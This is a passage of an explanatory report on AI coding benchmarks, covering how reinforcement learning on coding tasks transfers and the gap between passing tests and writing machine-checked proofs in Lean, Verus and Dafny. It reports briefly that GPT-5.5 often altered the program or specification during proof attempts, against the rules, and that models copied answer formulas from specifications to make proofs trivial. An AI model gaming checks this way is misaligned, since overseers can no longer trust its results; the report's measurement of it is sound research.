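| Using code libraries, complete prompt | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| Using code libraries, short prompt | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Working out a program's input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
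| Working out a program's output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, lenient answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved results in four of the five areas and made no difference to the use of libraries. With the five areas weighted equally, the imitation model lost an average of 1.3 points under strict marking in mathematics but gained 0.7 under lenient marking. Lenient marking also reduced the reinforcement learning model's gain in mathematics from 10.5 points to 2.8. The reinforcement learning model still scored higher than the imitation model in every comparison, though sometimes by very little.

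### Reinforcement learning on a very large model

The best evidence of transfer at a large scale comes from Surge AI, a company that builds training tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used 1,700 of these tasks to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. A thousand of the tasks were changes to repositories and the rest were command-line jobs. The reward for a repository task was

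R = (share of the requested checks that pass) × G,

where *G* is 1 if everything that worked before still works and 0 if the model broke anything. A model that passes 3 of 12 requested checks therefore earns 0.25, but a model that passes all 12 and breaks one old test earns nothing.

After training, the model's scores rose on all six outside benchmarks. The smallest gain was on SWE-bench Pro, one of the benchmarks closest to the training tasks, where the score rose from 60.1% to 64.8%. The DeepSWE score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%, and the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 67.4% to 82.0%. On SWE-Marathon, where agents build complete systems over several hours, the model solved five tasks in 20, up from one. Surge ran each benchmark only once after training, but the improvement across the benchmarks is too large to be due to chance. Surge also has a commercial interest in the result.

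Mehta and colleagues compared the two models' work on tasks that only the trained one could solve. One task listed 20 requirements for a web framework. The original model built almost everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model passed them all. Another task was to write a program to decompress files, with no existing program to check it against. The trained model first wrote a compressor so that it could make its own test files.

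These examples come from the trained model's successes, so they don't show how often it behaves this way. They do suggest that the training transferred because the model could not see the tests that graded it, which made careful checking worthwhile. Careful checking is useful for almost any program, although testing can't prove that a program is correct.

Some of these habits may not depend on code. An earlier study by the same group, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), trained a model on long office tasks that involved no programming. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

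### Why imitation may cause more damage

Imitation training, also called supervised fine-tuning, makes the model more likely to produce each word of a recorded solution. The model learns the solution's method along with its style and format, including tags that only one piece of agent software can parse. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts instead, so it is less likely to change habits that don't affect the score.

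*RL's Razor* (2025) supports this explanation. It reports that, across dozens of models trained with different settings, reinforcement learning damaged old skills less than imitation did at the same level of new skill. The amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. DeepSWE-Preview fits the pattern, since its developers used only reinforcement learning. But it started from a different model than the other six, so its better results may have another cause.

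Imitation doesn't always narrow a model, though. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary imitation can match or beat reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks if the training data is suitable. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always improve performance on other tasks. In *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026), a model trained this way on one narrow programming task showed no gain on HumanEval and little or no loss, scoring 80.9% compared with 82.3% before.

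### Format, variety and model size

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Gym*, used only imitation and still got broad gains. They trained models on simple repository tasks, such as finding the function that matches a description and leaving a comment there. None of the training tasks asked the model to fix a bug, write tests for a project or build a library. A 32B model nevertheless improved at all three:

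| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 7.0% | 32.4% |
| Writing tests (SWT-Bench Verified) | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| Building libraries (Commit-0 Lite) | 8.3% | 13.5% |

Their controlled experiments point to the output format as one cause. In the original training task, the model edited a file to add its plan as a comment. When the researchers had it give the plan in a message instead, performance on SWE-bench fell sharply. Training on competition problems also transferred poorly to SWE-bench, even when the problems were set in a dummy repository with the same tools, probably because they don't require a model to search through unfamiliar code.

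Xie and colleagues also tested models trained on R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, the collections used to train four of the models in the JetBrains study. The 32B versions both improved at building libraries, which also consists of editing a repository. On writing tests, the R2E-Gym model's score fell from 9.0% to 4.4%, while the SWE-smith model's score rose slightly to 10.6%. A shared format evidently helps, but it doesn't guarantee transfer.

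The variety of repositories in the training data also matters. Xie and colleagues got better results from 500 training examples when each came from a different repository than when they all came from seven. Using the same repositories as SWE-bench gave no advantage, so the models seem to have learned general working methods rather than facts about particular projects. OpenSWE draws on thousands of repositories, whereas the JetBrains researchers trained their own models on Django alone.

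Larger models seem less likely to mix up different formats. After training on SWE-smith, the 7B model in the JetBrains study dropped from 52.9% to 5.9% on generation, while the 32B model improved from 64.1% to 66.6%.

None of these experiments asked a model to write a machine-checked proof. In the toy model of tests and proofs, the number *s* measures how much practice at one skill helps another. Between kinds of programming, *s* seems clearly positive when the tasks have a similar form and the training is varied, but it can be zero or negative for a small model that imitates one kind of answer. A Lean proof looks very different from a Python patch, so a model trained only on patches might start badly at proofs. A little practice with the format would not be enough if the model had also never learned to find invariants.

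### From small open models to leading ones

The losses in the JetBrains study are probably weak evidence of how OpenAI's or Anthropic's models behave. The researchers studied models of at most 32 billion parameters that had received a final round of training on a single kind of task. Large developers train on a mix of many kinds of task, as Reflection did for Beam, and test on many benchmarks, so they can notice a loss and add data to correct it. They would miss a loss on proofs about programs, however, if they never measured it. The results from Kimi K2.7 Code suggest that test-based training can help a very large model well beyond its training tasks, though all six benchmarks involved agents and most of the work was programming.

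The JetBrains researchers accept that leading models have improved across many kinds of coding. When they ran commercial models on their Django tasks, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 on all three. Gemini 3 Pro, however, scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on generation (86.4% against 84.7%) and much lower on repair (61.0% against 79.7%). Newer models have replaced all of these, but the comparison shows that a capable model's score on one task may be a poor guide to its other skills.

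### Broader evaluation and its cost

The JetBrains researchers want to keep single benchmarks for quick comparisons during development, but not as evidence of general coding ability. They propose other methods for other purposes:

| Purpose | Proposed evaluation | Main cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Research on small models and new training methods | A suite covering many kinds of task | Years of maintenance, with little academic reward |
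| A narrow use, such as one company's code | People judge results on real tasks | Expensive, hard to scale, and standards vary |
| Leading general models | Open-ended work, such as a hackathon with randomly assigned AI assistants | Costly, and a public ranking could become another target |

In their own study, the researchers ran the 75-step agent test on only one model because they couldn't afford to run it on the others. Maintaining a suite costs even more, since somebody has to repair faulty tasks, look for leaked answers and add new material as models improve. The researchers suggest paying for this through grants and industry sponsorship, and creating conference tracks that reward people for maintaining benchmarks as well as inventing them.

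JetBrains Research's *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* recommends that individual programmers try several models on their own daily work. A company may even prefer a narrow model, because a coding agent specialised to one repository doesn't need to be good at anything else. *SERA* (2026) puts the cost of that specialisation at about $1,300.

A broad suite also needs an agreed list of the skills that make up coding ability. Two of the JetBrains researchers drew up an example list, which ranges from planning a system to translating it into another language, but they warn that it needs proper research before use. Its entry for testing and verification covers writing unit, integration and regression tests. A suite based on that list would be far broader than SWE-bench but would still not require models to prove that code is correct.

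## The measured gap between passing tests and writing proofs

A coding score doesn't measure how well a model writes proofs, so several groups asked models to write proofs. Their results, published between September 2025 and May 2026, are the main evidence that models with high test scores had not learned to prove programs correct.

### Fifty attempts to prove, fifty to refute

Amrollahi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 the tasks from two Lean benchmarks. Lean lets a model write a program and a proof about it in the same file. Verina has 189 tasks, 108 of them basic and 81 advanced. VeriBench has 153, including 55 adapted from HumanEval, 41 beginners' exercises and 32 functions from Python's standard library. Each task calls for a single function and comes with a formal specification and tests. *VERINA* (2025) describes the tests as Lean statements beginning with `#guard`,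 which check the function's output for particular inputs.

Each task went through the same steps:

1. The model reads the specification and writes a program, without seeing the benchmark's own solution or proof.
2. Lean compiles the program. If this fails, the model has up to three retries.
3. Lean runs the tests.
4. If the program passes, the model has 50 attempts to prove that it meets the specification, and sees Lean's error messages after each failure.
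5. If all 50 fail, the model has 50 more attempts to prove the opposite, that the program breaks the specification on some permitted input.

Amrollahi and colleagues call a program "prover-limited" if it passes its tests but the model can neither prove nor refute it.

| Outcome | Claude, Verina | GPT-5.1, Verina | Claude, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |
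| Failed a test | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Passed, proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed, proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed, neither (prover-limited) | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |

On Verina, Claude proved 29 of the 142 programs that passed their tests (20%), and GPT-5.1 proved 35 of 136 (26%). On VeriBench they proved 1 of 60 and 1 of 44, or about 2% each.

The models also had trouble before they reached the proofs. Between 20% and 37% of the programs never compiled, and GPT-5.1 passed the tests on only 44 of the 153 VeriBench tasks. More than a third of VeriBench comes from HumanEval, which Amrollahi and colleagues describe as effectively saturated in its original Python form, so some of the difficulty probably comes from writing programs in Lean.

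### Most of the unproved programs were probably correct

None of the 382 programs that passed their tests was shown to be incorrect. Amrollahi and colleagues suggest that either the programs were correct, so no counterexample existed, or the models failed to find one. They think the first explanation is more plausible because the tasks are simple, and they accept that most of the unproved programs are probably correct. Every program they inspected was correct, but they don't say how many they inspected. Based on the counts alone, anywhere from 20% to 100% of Claude's test-passing programs on Verina could be correct.

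They also argue that refuting a program is harder than proving one, because the model has to guess a failing input, then prove that the specification permits it and that the output is wrong. This seems doubtful for many short functions. To refute the faulty largest-number program, a model needs only the list [-3, -1], and Lean can compute the rest. Refutation is harder when the postcondition can't be checked by computation, for instance because it is a statement about every integer. The models refuted none of the 316 unproved programs, so there is some evidence that few were wrong, but it is weak because both models struggled with Lean.

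The experiment measured how often a model could justify programs that were mostly right, so it doesn't support the idea that training on tests leads to wrong code. A critic might say that it treats correct programs as a problem. Amrollahi and colleagues reply that the model still gave the user no machine-checked reason to trust those programs, which is a good reply if the question is how much assurance a model can provide.

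### Six bugs from SWE-bench

Verina and VeriBench contain only small, self-contained functions. To show that specifications can also catch faults in real projects, Amrollahi and colleagues wrote Lean versions of six bugs from SWE-bench, two each from SymPy, scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and Astropy. For each bug they wrote one specification, then showed that the corrected code satisfies it and the old code does not.

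SymPy's derangement bug was in a filter that compared each candidate with the sorted sequence instead of the original. Let *σ* be the original sequence and *p* a candidate rearrangement. The specification says that, for all *σ* and *p*,

if the filter accepts *p*, then pᵢ ≠ σᵢ at every position *i*.

The old filter accepts *p* when *σ* and *p* are both [1, 0], and that one example proves the old code wrong. The corrected filter compares *p* with *σ* itself, so the specification follows almost immediately.

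This example favors proofs because the specification is just the definition of a derangement, so whoever writes it doesn't have to think of unsorted inputs. Anyone trying to prove the old filter correct would have got stuck on the difference between *σ* and its sorted version, whereas a tester would have caught the bug only by choosing an unsorted sequence.

The six cases are a favourable selection, though, because Amrollahi and colleagues chose them for clarity from about twenty attempts. Some of the other attempts relied on simplifications that did not carry over to the rest of the project. The researchers also knew each bug before they wrote its specification, and each specification covers only the property that the bug violates. For example, a derangement filter that rejected every candidate would satisfy the specification above. The proofs are also about short Lean models of the Python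 code, not the code itself.

The specifications at least took little work to write, with a median length of 28 lines of Lean per case. But the faulty code came from the projects' own histories, and the researchers formalized it by hand, so the cases are evidence about the limits of test suites and don't measure how well a model can write proofs.

### The same models in three languages

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues had run a larger test with nine models. They gave each model a formal specification and asked for a program with a proof, a task they call vericoding. On most tasks, a model had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages between them. It could also rewrite the program to make the proof easier, which the experiment with Claude and GPT-5.1 did not allow.

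The headline success rates were 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. They count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, so no single model did as well.

| Measure | Lean | Verus | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by at least one model | 27% | 44% | 82% |
| Solved by the best single model | 17.9% | 30.9% | 67.5% |
| Verina tasks only, solved by at least one model | 25.4% | 46.8% | 87.3% |

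The benchmark's mix of tasks differs between languages, so the last row is the fairest comparison. That row covers Verina in the original Lean and in translations to the other two languages, although the translations don't include every task.

Dafny leaves much less for the model to write. For the corrected largest-number program, the model would add a few lines to the loop:

```dafny
while i < |xs|
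  invariant 1 <= i <= |xs|
  invariant m in xs
  invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> xs[k] <= m
```

The solver does the rest. In Lean, the usual approach is induction on the list. A first attempt would often fail, because the running maximum can change with each element and the induction hypothesis applies only to its old value. The model has to find and prove a more general statement: for any starting value *m*, the result is either *m* or an element of the list, and it is at least as large as *m* and every element. The model must then justify each step, although Lean's automated tactics can fill in some.

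Bursuc and colleagues suggest further reasons for the differences. Dafny uses ordinary mathematical integers, while Verus must also handle Rust's machine integers, which can overflow. Verus is also newer, so models have seen less of it. They think models do poorly in Lean mainly because the Lean code these models were trained on is mostly mathematics rather than programs.

The same nine models produced all three columns, so any effect of coding leaderboards on their training was already in the models before they attempted any of the languages. Leaderboards therefore can't directly explain why the success rate was more than three times as high in Dafny as in Lean, though they could have lowered all three results. The Dafny scores suggest that the models could often find an invariant, which is the part of the proof that requires understanding why the program works.

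### GPT-5.5 on competition problems

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) reports the widest gap. The benchmark has 946 problems from the competition sites LeetCode and Codeforces. Each problem has an English description, a Verus specification, a Rust solution that the site's judge accepted, a Verus proof and two sets of tests. One set contains correct outputs, and the other contains wrong outputs that a complete specification should reject.

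Having all these parts allowed the researchers to test each skill separately. GPT-5.5 had the highest score among ten models on each of these tasks:

| Task | First-attempt success |
|---|---|
| Write the program from the description | 92.18% |
| Write the specification from the description | 48.31% |
| Prove a given program against a given specification | 13.95% |
| Write all three from the description | 5.29% |

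In the proof task, the model already has a correct program and a correct specification, and only has to add the invariants, intermediate assertions and supporting lemmas that Verus needs. The score of 13.95% therefore can't be due to trouble finding an algorithm or understanding the question.

The gap partly reflects failures that have little to do with proving. A revised version of the paper, with 1,006 problems, reports similar results for GPT-5.5, which scored 97.51% on programs and 13.82% on proofs. In 36% of its failed proof attempts, or about 31% of all problems, GPT-5.5 had changed the program or the specification, which the rules forbid. Syntax errors were the largest category of failure for every model. Such mistakes count against a model that has to produce a usable proof, but they don't show that it could not have found the argument.

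### What a gap between two scores can show

None of these studies trained a model. They measured finished models, so they cannot separate the effect of leaderboards from everything else that shaped those models. Proof scores could be lower than coding scores because test-only leaderboards held proof generation back, because proofs are harder, or because the researchers gave the models too little room to write them.

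The size of the gap is hard to interpret for the same reason. We have no reason to expect a model trained equally on programs and proofs to score equally on both, so the 78-point difference doesn't measure how much developers neglected proofs.

To compare models over time, Amrollahi and colleagues gave the same 20 Verina tasks to ten OpenAI and Anthropic models, from o1 to Claude Opus 4.7. The share of programs that passed their tests rose to 100% or close to it, while the share of proofs that Lean accepted stayed in single digits. The training argument predicts this pattern, but the evidence is limited. With 20 tasks, a single-digit percentage means one proof or none, and a model able to prove one such task in ten would still score that low about 39% of the time. Each model also had at most ten retries per proof, and the researchers call the comparison illustrative.

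Results on Dafny show a different trend over part of the same period. Bursuc and colleagues report a rise from 68% to 96%, but the first figure is for one model and the second combines the results of several. The rise between single models is smaller, from 68% for Claude 3 Opus to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1. That is still a large improvement in a kind of proof that the prominent coding leaderboards did not reward.

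### Proofs are longer and harder

In the original version of VeriContest, the median program has 32 lines, while the median proof has 83 and the longest has 1,226. A proof also has to account for every permitted input, whereas a programmer can often reuse a familiar algorithm without being able to explain exactly why it works.

People found the proofs hard too. While the benchmark was being built, a coding agent had 20 minutes to verify each problem. If it failed, an expert had another 20 minutes to guide it or finish the proof by hand. According to the revised paper, the agent and experts gave up on 354 of the 1,360 problems they attempted, or 26%. The most common failures were in proving that a greedy or dynamic-programming algorithm finds the best answer.

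Difficulty affected the models' proofs much more than their code. In the revised results, GPT-5.5 wrote at least 98% of the programs correctly at every level of Codeforces difficulty, but its success at proofs fell from 30.4% on the easiest group to 3.7% on the hardest. It may have done well on the code partly because it had already seen solutions to these problems, many of which are public. Harder problems also require longer arguments, which could lower proof scores even if leaderboards didn't rank models only by tests.

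### Models have seen few proofs about programs

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues also measured how much of their benchmark resembles public code. They searched about 2.7 million Rust files for every sequence of ten tokens in the benchmark. On average, they found 28.1% of the sequences from the programs, 6.1% of those from the specifications and 0.7% of those from the proofs. These results suggest that a model trained on public Rust would have seen plenty of code like the benchmark's programs and almost nothing like its proofs. However, the researchers didn't measure any company's training data, and developers can generate proofs that never appear in public.

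Inexperience with formal notation also hurt the models even when they didn't have to prove anything. When the researchers replaced the English description with the formal specification, GPT-5.5's success rate at writing programs fell from 97.51% to 77.44%. Adding the description back raised it only to 84.49%. A common mistake was to copy types that exist only in Verus specifications into the program itself.

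Leaderboards don't fully explain the shortage of proofs, because verification was rare long before anyone ranked language models, but they could have prolonged it. Developers can create training data by having a model write many proofs and keeping those that the checker accepts, and competition over proof scores would have given them more reason to do so. The measurements fit this explanation, but they would look the same if developers had tried to create such data and found it difficult.

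### How the models had to work

Amrollahi and colleagues allowed fifty attempts but limited each response to 4,096 tokens and used the providers' default settings. Yao's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), reports that several closely related models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, do no separate reasoning by default. Claude and GPT-5.1 may therefore have started writing each proof without reasoning first. If they did reason first, the reasoning and the proof would have shared the 4,096 tokens. Yao found that even with a limit four times as high, GPT-5.5 often used all its tokens on reasoning and returned no answer.

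Yao tested the effect of such limits on 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark, including all 189 from Verina. The first setup closely followed Bursuc and colleagues' setup, with five attempts and reasoning switched off. With this setup, GPT-5.4 solved 21.7% of the Verina tasks. Yao then let the model reason, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library. The model could make ten calls, each either a search or a submitted solution.

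| GPT-5.4 on Verina | Solved |
|---|---|
| No reasoning or search, five attempts | 21.7% |
| Reasoning, memory and search, ten calls | 60.3% |
| Reasoning, memory and search, 50 calls | 96.3% |

Across all 423 tasks, GPT-5.4 submitted an average of about 3.5 solutions per task in the ten-call version, fewer than the five allowed in the original setup, so the first improvement did not come from extra submissions. Yao changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning and how much from search or memory. Allowing more calls in the new setup clearly helped too. On 62 harder tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, GPT-5.4 solved 12 within ten calls and 54 within 50.

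VeriContest's one-attempt scores have a similar limitation. In the revised paper, GPT-5.5 proved 14.5% of a 200-problem sample after one round of corrections and 48.5% after ten. With ten independent attempts and no error messages, it proved only 20.5%. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, also warn against comparing one-attempt scores with those of a model that can revise its work. When they later gave the newer Claude Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, it proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten.

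Amrollahi and colleagues anticipated the objection that a stronger prover would close the gap, and replied that this is the research they want to encourage. They also call their result a lower bound on the gap, because realistic software would be harder to verify than Verina's small functions. That is reasonable for harder software, but not for Verina itself, where GPT-5.4 solved 96.3% of the tasks in Yao's experiment, leaving little room for a gap. The two experiments don't match exactly, because GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5.1 and Yao let it change its program while working on the proof.

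Extra calls helped some models less than others. With 50 calls, GPT-5.4-mini solved 57.1% of the Verina tasks and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 25.4%. Too few attempts can't be the only reason for these models' low proof scores.

The GPT-5.4 comparison weakens the training argument more. With the same training, the model solved 21.7% of the tasks in the first setup and 96.3% in the other, so the low score can't mean that training had left it unable to write such proofs.

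## How models came to prove most benchmark programs during 2026

By November 2026, a cheap open-weight model could prove correct almost every program in Verina, the benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 had failed to prove most of the programs they wrote. The prominent coding leaderboards still judged code almost entirely by tests and written rubrics, so they gave little credit for proofs. The rise came partly from better software around the models and partly from better models, though it is much less clear why the models improved.

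### Proofs for a few cents each

*EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that completes Lean proofs. The service runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, without fine-tuning. The researchers tested it on three benchmarks about programs. In Verina, the model received a program and its specification and had to write the proof. In AlgoVeri, which has 77 classical algorithms, it had to write both the program and the proof. NTP4VC has 600 verification conditions, logical statements that must be proved to show that a program is correct.

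| Benchmark | Proved | Proved in the first run | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | 188 of 189 | 89.4% | $0.056 |
| AlgoVeri | 77 of 77 | 85.7% | $0.091 |
| NTP4VC | 585 of 600 | 92.7% | $0.098 |

The model also proved that the last Verina statement is false, because it lacks a necessary precondition, and refuted nine of the NTP4VC conditions. The costs include failed runs and are based on DeepSeek's off-peak prices.

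The model reads the file, tries up to 32 candidate steps at once in Lean, edits the proof and repeats. When it submits a proof, a separate checker rebuilds the original statement, confirms that the model has not changed it, rejects proofs with gaps or extra axioms, and replays the proof in Lean's kernel. If a run fails, a new one starts from the saved file and notes. A single response could use up to 300,000 tokens, compared with 4,096 in the experiment by Amrollahi and colleagues, although most proofs needed far fewer.

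Amrollahi and colleagues had also asked their models to write the Verina programs, so the two results are for different tasks. The difference probably matters little, because GPT-5.4 also wrote its own programs in Yao's experiment and solved nearly all of Verina.

### Every theorem in VeriContest

VeriContest had shown the widest gap, with GPT-5.5 proving about 14% of the benchmark's programs on the first attempt. In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues at Asymptotic, a company that verifies Rust programs for customers, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems from VeriContest's 1,007 problems. The run used three agents in parallel, took about 35 hours and cost $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

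The proofs are in Lean instead of Verus. Asymptotic's software translates each Rust program and its specification into Lean, then turns the specification into one or more theorems. In the problem Reverse Integer, a function must reverse the digits of a 32-bit integer and return 0 if the result doesn't fit. The program sets the sign aside and then runs this loop:

```rust
while cur != 0 {
    // return 0 if the next line would overflow
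    res = res * 10 + cur % 10;
    cur = cur / 10;
}
```

For the input 123, `cur` and `res` go from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and finally (0, 321). To prove the loop correct, the model needs an invariant that connects these intermediate states to the right answer. Let F(cur, res) be the answer that the specification gives when the digits in `cur` still have to be added to `res`, and let R be the final answer. Claude's invariant was

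cur ≥ 0, res ≥ 0 and F(cur, res) = R.

The invariant holds at the start because R is defined as F of the original digits and 0. Each pass moves one digit across, as the definition of F does, so the value of F doesn't change. If the new number would be too large, the program and F both give 0. When no digits remain, F(0, res) is `res`, so `res` equals R.

Claude found such proofs through repeated checking:

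1. A fixed sequence of Lean tactics tries the theorem first and leaves whatever it cannot prove.
2. The agent reads the program, the problem description and the theorem, then drafts a proof. It can run Lean on scratch copies as often as it likes.
3. It submits the proof. The official check confirms that the agent changed nothing else and used only Lean's three standard axioms.
4. If the check fails, the agent revises the proof using the error messages. It has up to 40 submissions and three hours.
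5. The software checks every accepted proof again in a clean copy of the project.

Reverse Integer took three submissions and about two minutes, and the proof added about 150 lines of Lean. Across the benchmark, the check accepted 944 proofs on the first submission, and no proof needed more than seven submissions. The agent could test drafts before submitting, so these are not first-attempt scores in the usual sense.

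VeriContest also leaves out the quarter or so of candidate problems that its builders had failed to verify, presumably including many of the hardest.

The proofs also depend on an accurate translation. Serbanuta and colleagues ran the Lean versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched the Rust program's. Tests also confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translated specifications. An agent reviewed the rest, some only by sample, and found no errors. So even with proofs, tests provide much of the evidence that the theorems describe the original programs.

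For small programs, stronger provers largely closed the gap that Amrollahi and colleagues had measured. "Prover-limited" mostly described one model working with one budget, rather than a lasting property of the programs. This does little to weaken their case for benchmarks that require proofs, because such a benchmark would have recorded the improvement. How much it weakens their training argument depends on why the provers got stronger. Training may have added nothing if the gains came entirely from software around the models, but if the models themselves improved, something in their training improved their ability to generate proofs.

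### What feedback and planning add

Some of the improvement clearly came from the software. An earlier evaluation found that Claude Opus 4.5 could prove only 10% of Verina with 16 rounds of revision. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) raised the same model's success rate to 74.1% by running 16 agents on each task, with up to 32 rounds each.

In WybeCoder, the model writes a program with invariants, and the software works out which conditions must be proved about them. An automatic solver tries to prove each condition, and the model proves the remaining ones in Lean. If a condition looks unprovable, the model can change the invariant or the program.

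WybeCoder had a much larger budget and a solver, so the comparison doesn't show how much feedback alone contributed. The 74.1% includes 12 specifications that the model proved no program could satisfy. Without them, the rate is about 68%.

Gloeckle and colleagues also found that some Verina specifications contain a formula that computes the answer. A model can copy the formula into its program, which makes the proof trivial. When they began rejecting programs that relied on such formulas to compute the answer, the success rate of one GPT-5 system fell from 75.1% to 51.9%. The scores above exclude these programs. Scores from systems without this check may include proofs that needed very little reasoning.

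Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P3*, tested whether a model does better when it plans the program and proof together. Their example is also the largest number in a non-empty list. A recursive program avoids the more general statement that the proof of a running maximum needs:

```lean
def largest : List Int → Int
  | [] => 0
  | [x] => x
  | x :: y :: t => max x (largest (y :: t))
```

The answer is either the first element or the largest of the rest, and the induction hypothesis covers the rest. The specification excludes the empty list, so the 0 does not affect correctness. A model that reasons about the proof before writing the program can choose this version.

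Li and colleagues ran four models on three benchmarks with the same tools, a budget of $30 and three hours per task. Joint planning gave the best result in all 12 comparisons, by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points over the better of two alternatives. One alternative was an ordinary agent with Lean tools, and the other wrote the program before starting the proof. For Claude Opus 4.7 they added a version that planned only the program:

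| Claude Opus 4.7 | Verina | AlgoVeri |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with Lean tools | 68.8% | 39.0% |
| Program first, then proof | 68.3% | 40.3% |
| Planned program, then proof | 69.8% | 44.8% |
| Program and proof planned together | 74.6% | 48.1% |

Each setting ran only once, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. But the effect went in the same direction across models and benchmarks, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

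The 48.1% on AlgoVeri is well below EUREKA's 100%, but Li and colleagues set a harder task. The specifications in AlgoVeri and Verina don't require efficiency, so a program that takes exponential time can satisfy them. Li and colleagues therefore told the models which algorithm or running time to use and counted only solutions that complied. EUREKA's checker accepted any program that met the formal specification.

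Special procedures seem to add less to newer models. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested several models on 100 proofs from real verification projects, including compilers and type systems. GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort solved 93 in Codex, OpenAI's ordinary coding agent, and 100 with Lwin's extra tools and reviewer. Claude Opus 5 at high effort solved all 100 either way. Since 100 is the maximum, the benchmark can't measure any further advantage. The choice of agent still mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 67 of the same tasks in OpenCode, a different coding agent.

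### Newer models with the same procedure

Serbanuta and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the models themselves improved. They chose ten theorems of varying difficulty from the VeriContest run and gave them to nine models, each at five levels of reasoning effort. A model could make ten submissions per theorem and had three hours. The table shows four of the nine models.

| Effort | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
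|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 of 9 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Medium | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| High | 0 of 9 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Extra high | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Maximum | 0 of 9 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 attempts, while Haiku 5.5 succeeded in 48 of 50. Ten theorems are too few to rank the stronger models, but the gap between these two is far too large to be chance. Both used the same tools, instructions and limits, so improvements in the software around the model can't explain it.

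GPT-6 Luna's score depended heavily on its effort setting. At low effort it appeared unable to prove anything, but at the two highest settings it proved most of the theorems. In a second run over the whole benchmark, Luna tried all 1,325 theorems at extra-high effort and proved 1,146, and Opus 5.5 proved the other 179. The recorded cost was $643, about a third of the cost of using Opus alone.

The Haiku comparison doesn't show what Anthropic changed. The newer model could have had more training on Lean, more training on tests, better general reasoning, or all of these.

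### Training on proofs

Some developers train models on proofs. DeepSeek, for example, built DeepSeek-Prover-V2 specifically for Lean and trained it with reinforcement learning. It could have used similar material for its general models. Ganguly and colleagues state that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no task-specific training, but this covers only their own work, not how much Lean DeepSeek had already used. The same uncertainty applies to the studies of Claude and GPT models.

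PutnamBench also gives developers a public target for this kind of training. It has 672 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and its leaderboard counts only problems for which a system has produced a valid Lean proof. In 2025 the specialised model Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 12.8%. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) cites a January 2026 announcement by the company Logical Intelligence that its system Aleph had solved every problem. By 13 November the leaderboard showed five systems at 100%.

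PutnamBench seems to play much the same role for proofs as SWE-bench does for coding. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a family of specially trained provers, reports its place on the leaderboard, and highlights its result among open models. But several of the best systems did no training of their own. One of them, Lwin's, combined Claude Opus 5 with extra tools and solved all 672 problems. For those systems, the leaderboard encouraged better software, and any effect on training would have come from the companies that supplied the models.

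Practice at mathematical proofs might not help much with programs. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to verify programs, which learns to split a difficult goal into smaller lemmas. Its comparison with other models, as Ganguly and colleagues report it in the EUREKA study, includes provers trained for mathematics:

| Models | Attempts per task | Verina | AlgoVeri |
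|---|---|---|---|
| Five general models | 128 | 10.6–19.6% | 5.2–18.2% |
| Four provers trained for mathematics | 128 | 15.9–24.3% | 19.5–23.4% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | 32 | 68.8% | 62.3% |

The mathematics provers did only slightly better than the general models on Verina. Goedel-Code-Prover, a small model, did far better than both groups, which suggests that a developer can build the ability to prove programs directly and fairly cheaply. Its method of splitting up goals also contributed, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that method from the effect of training.

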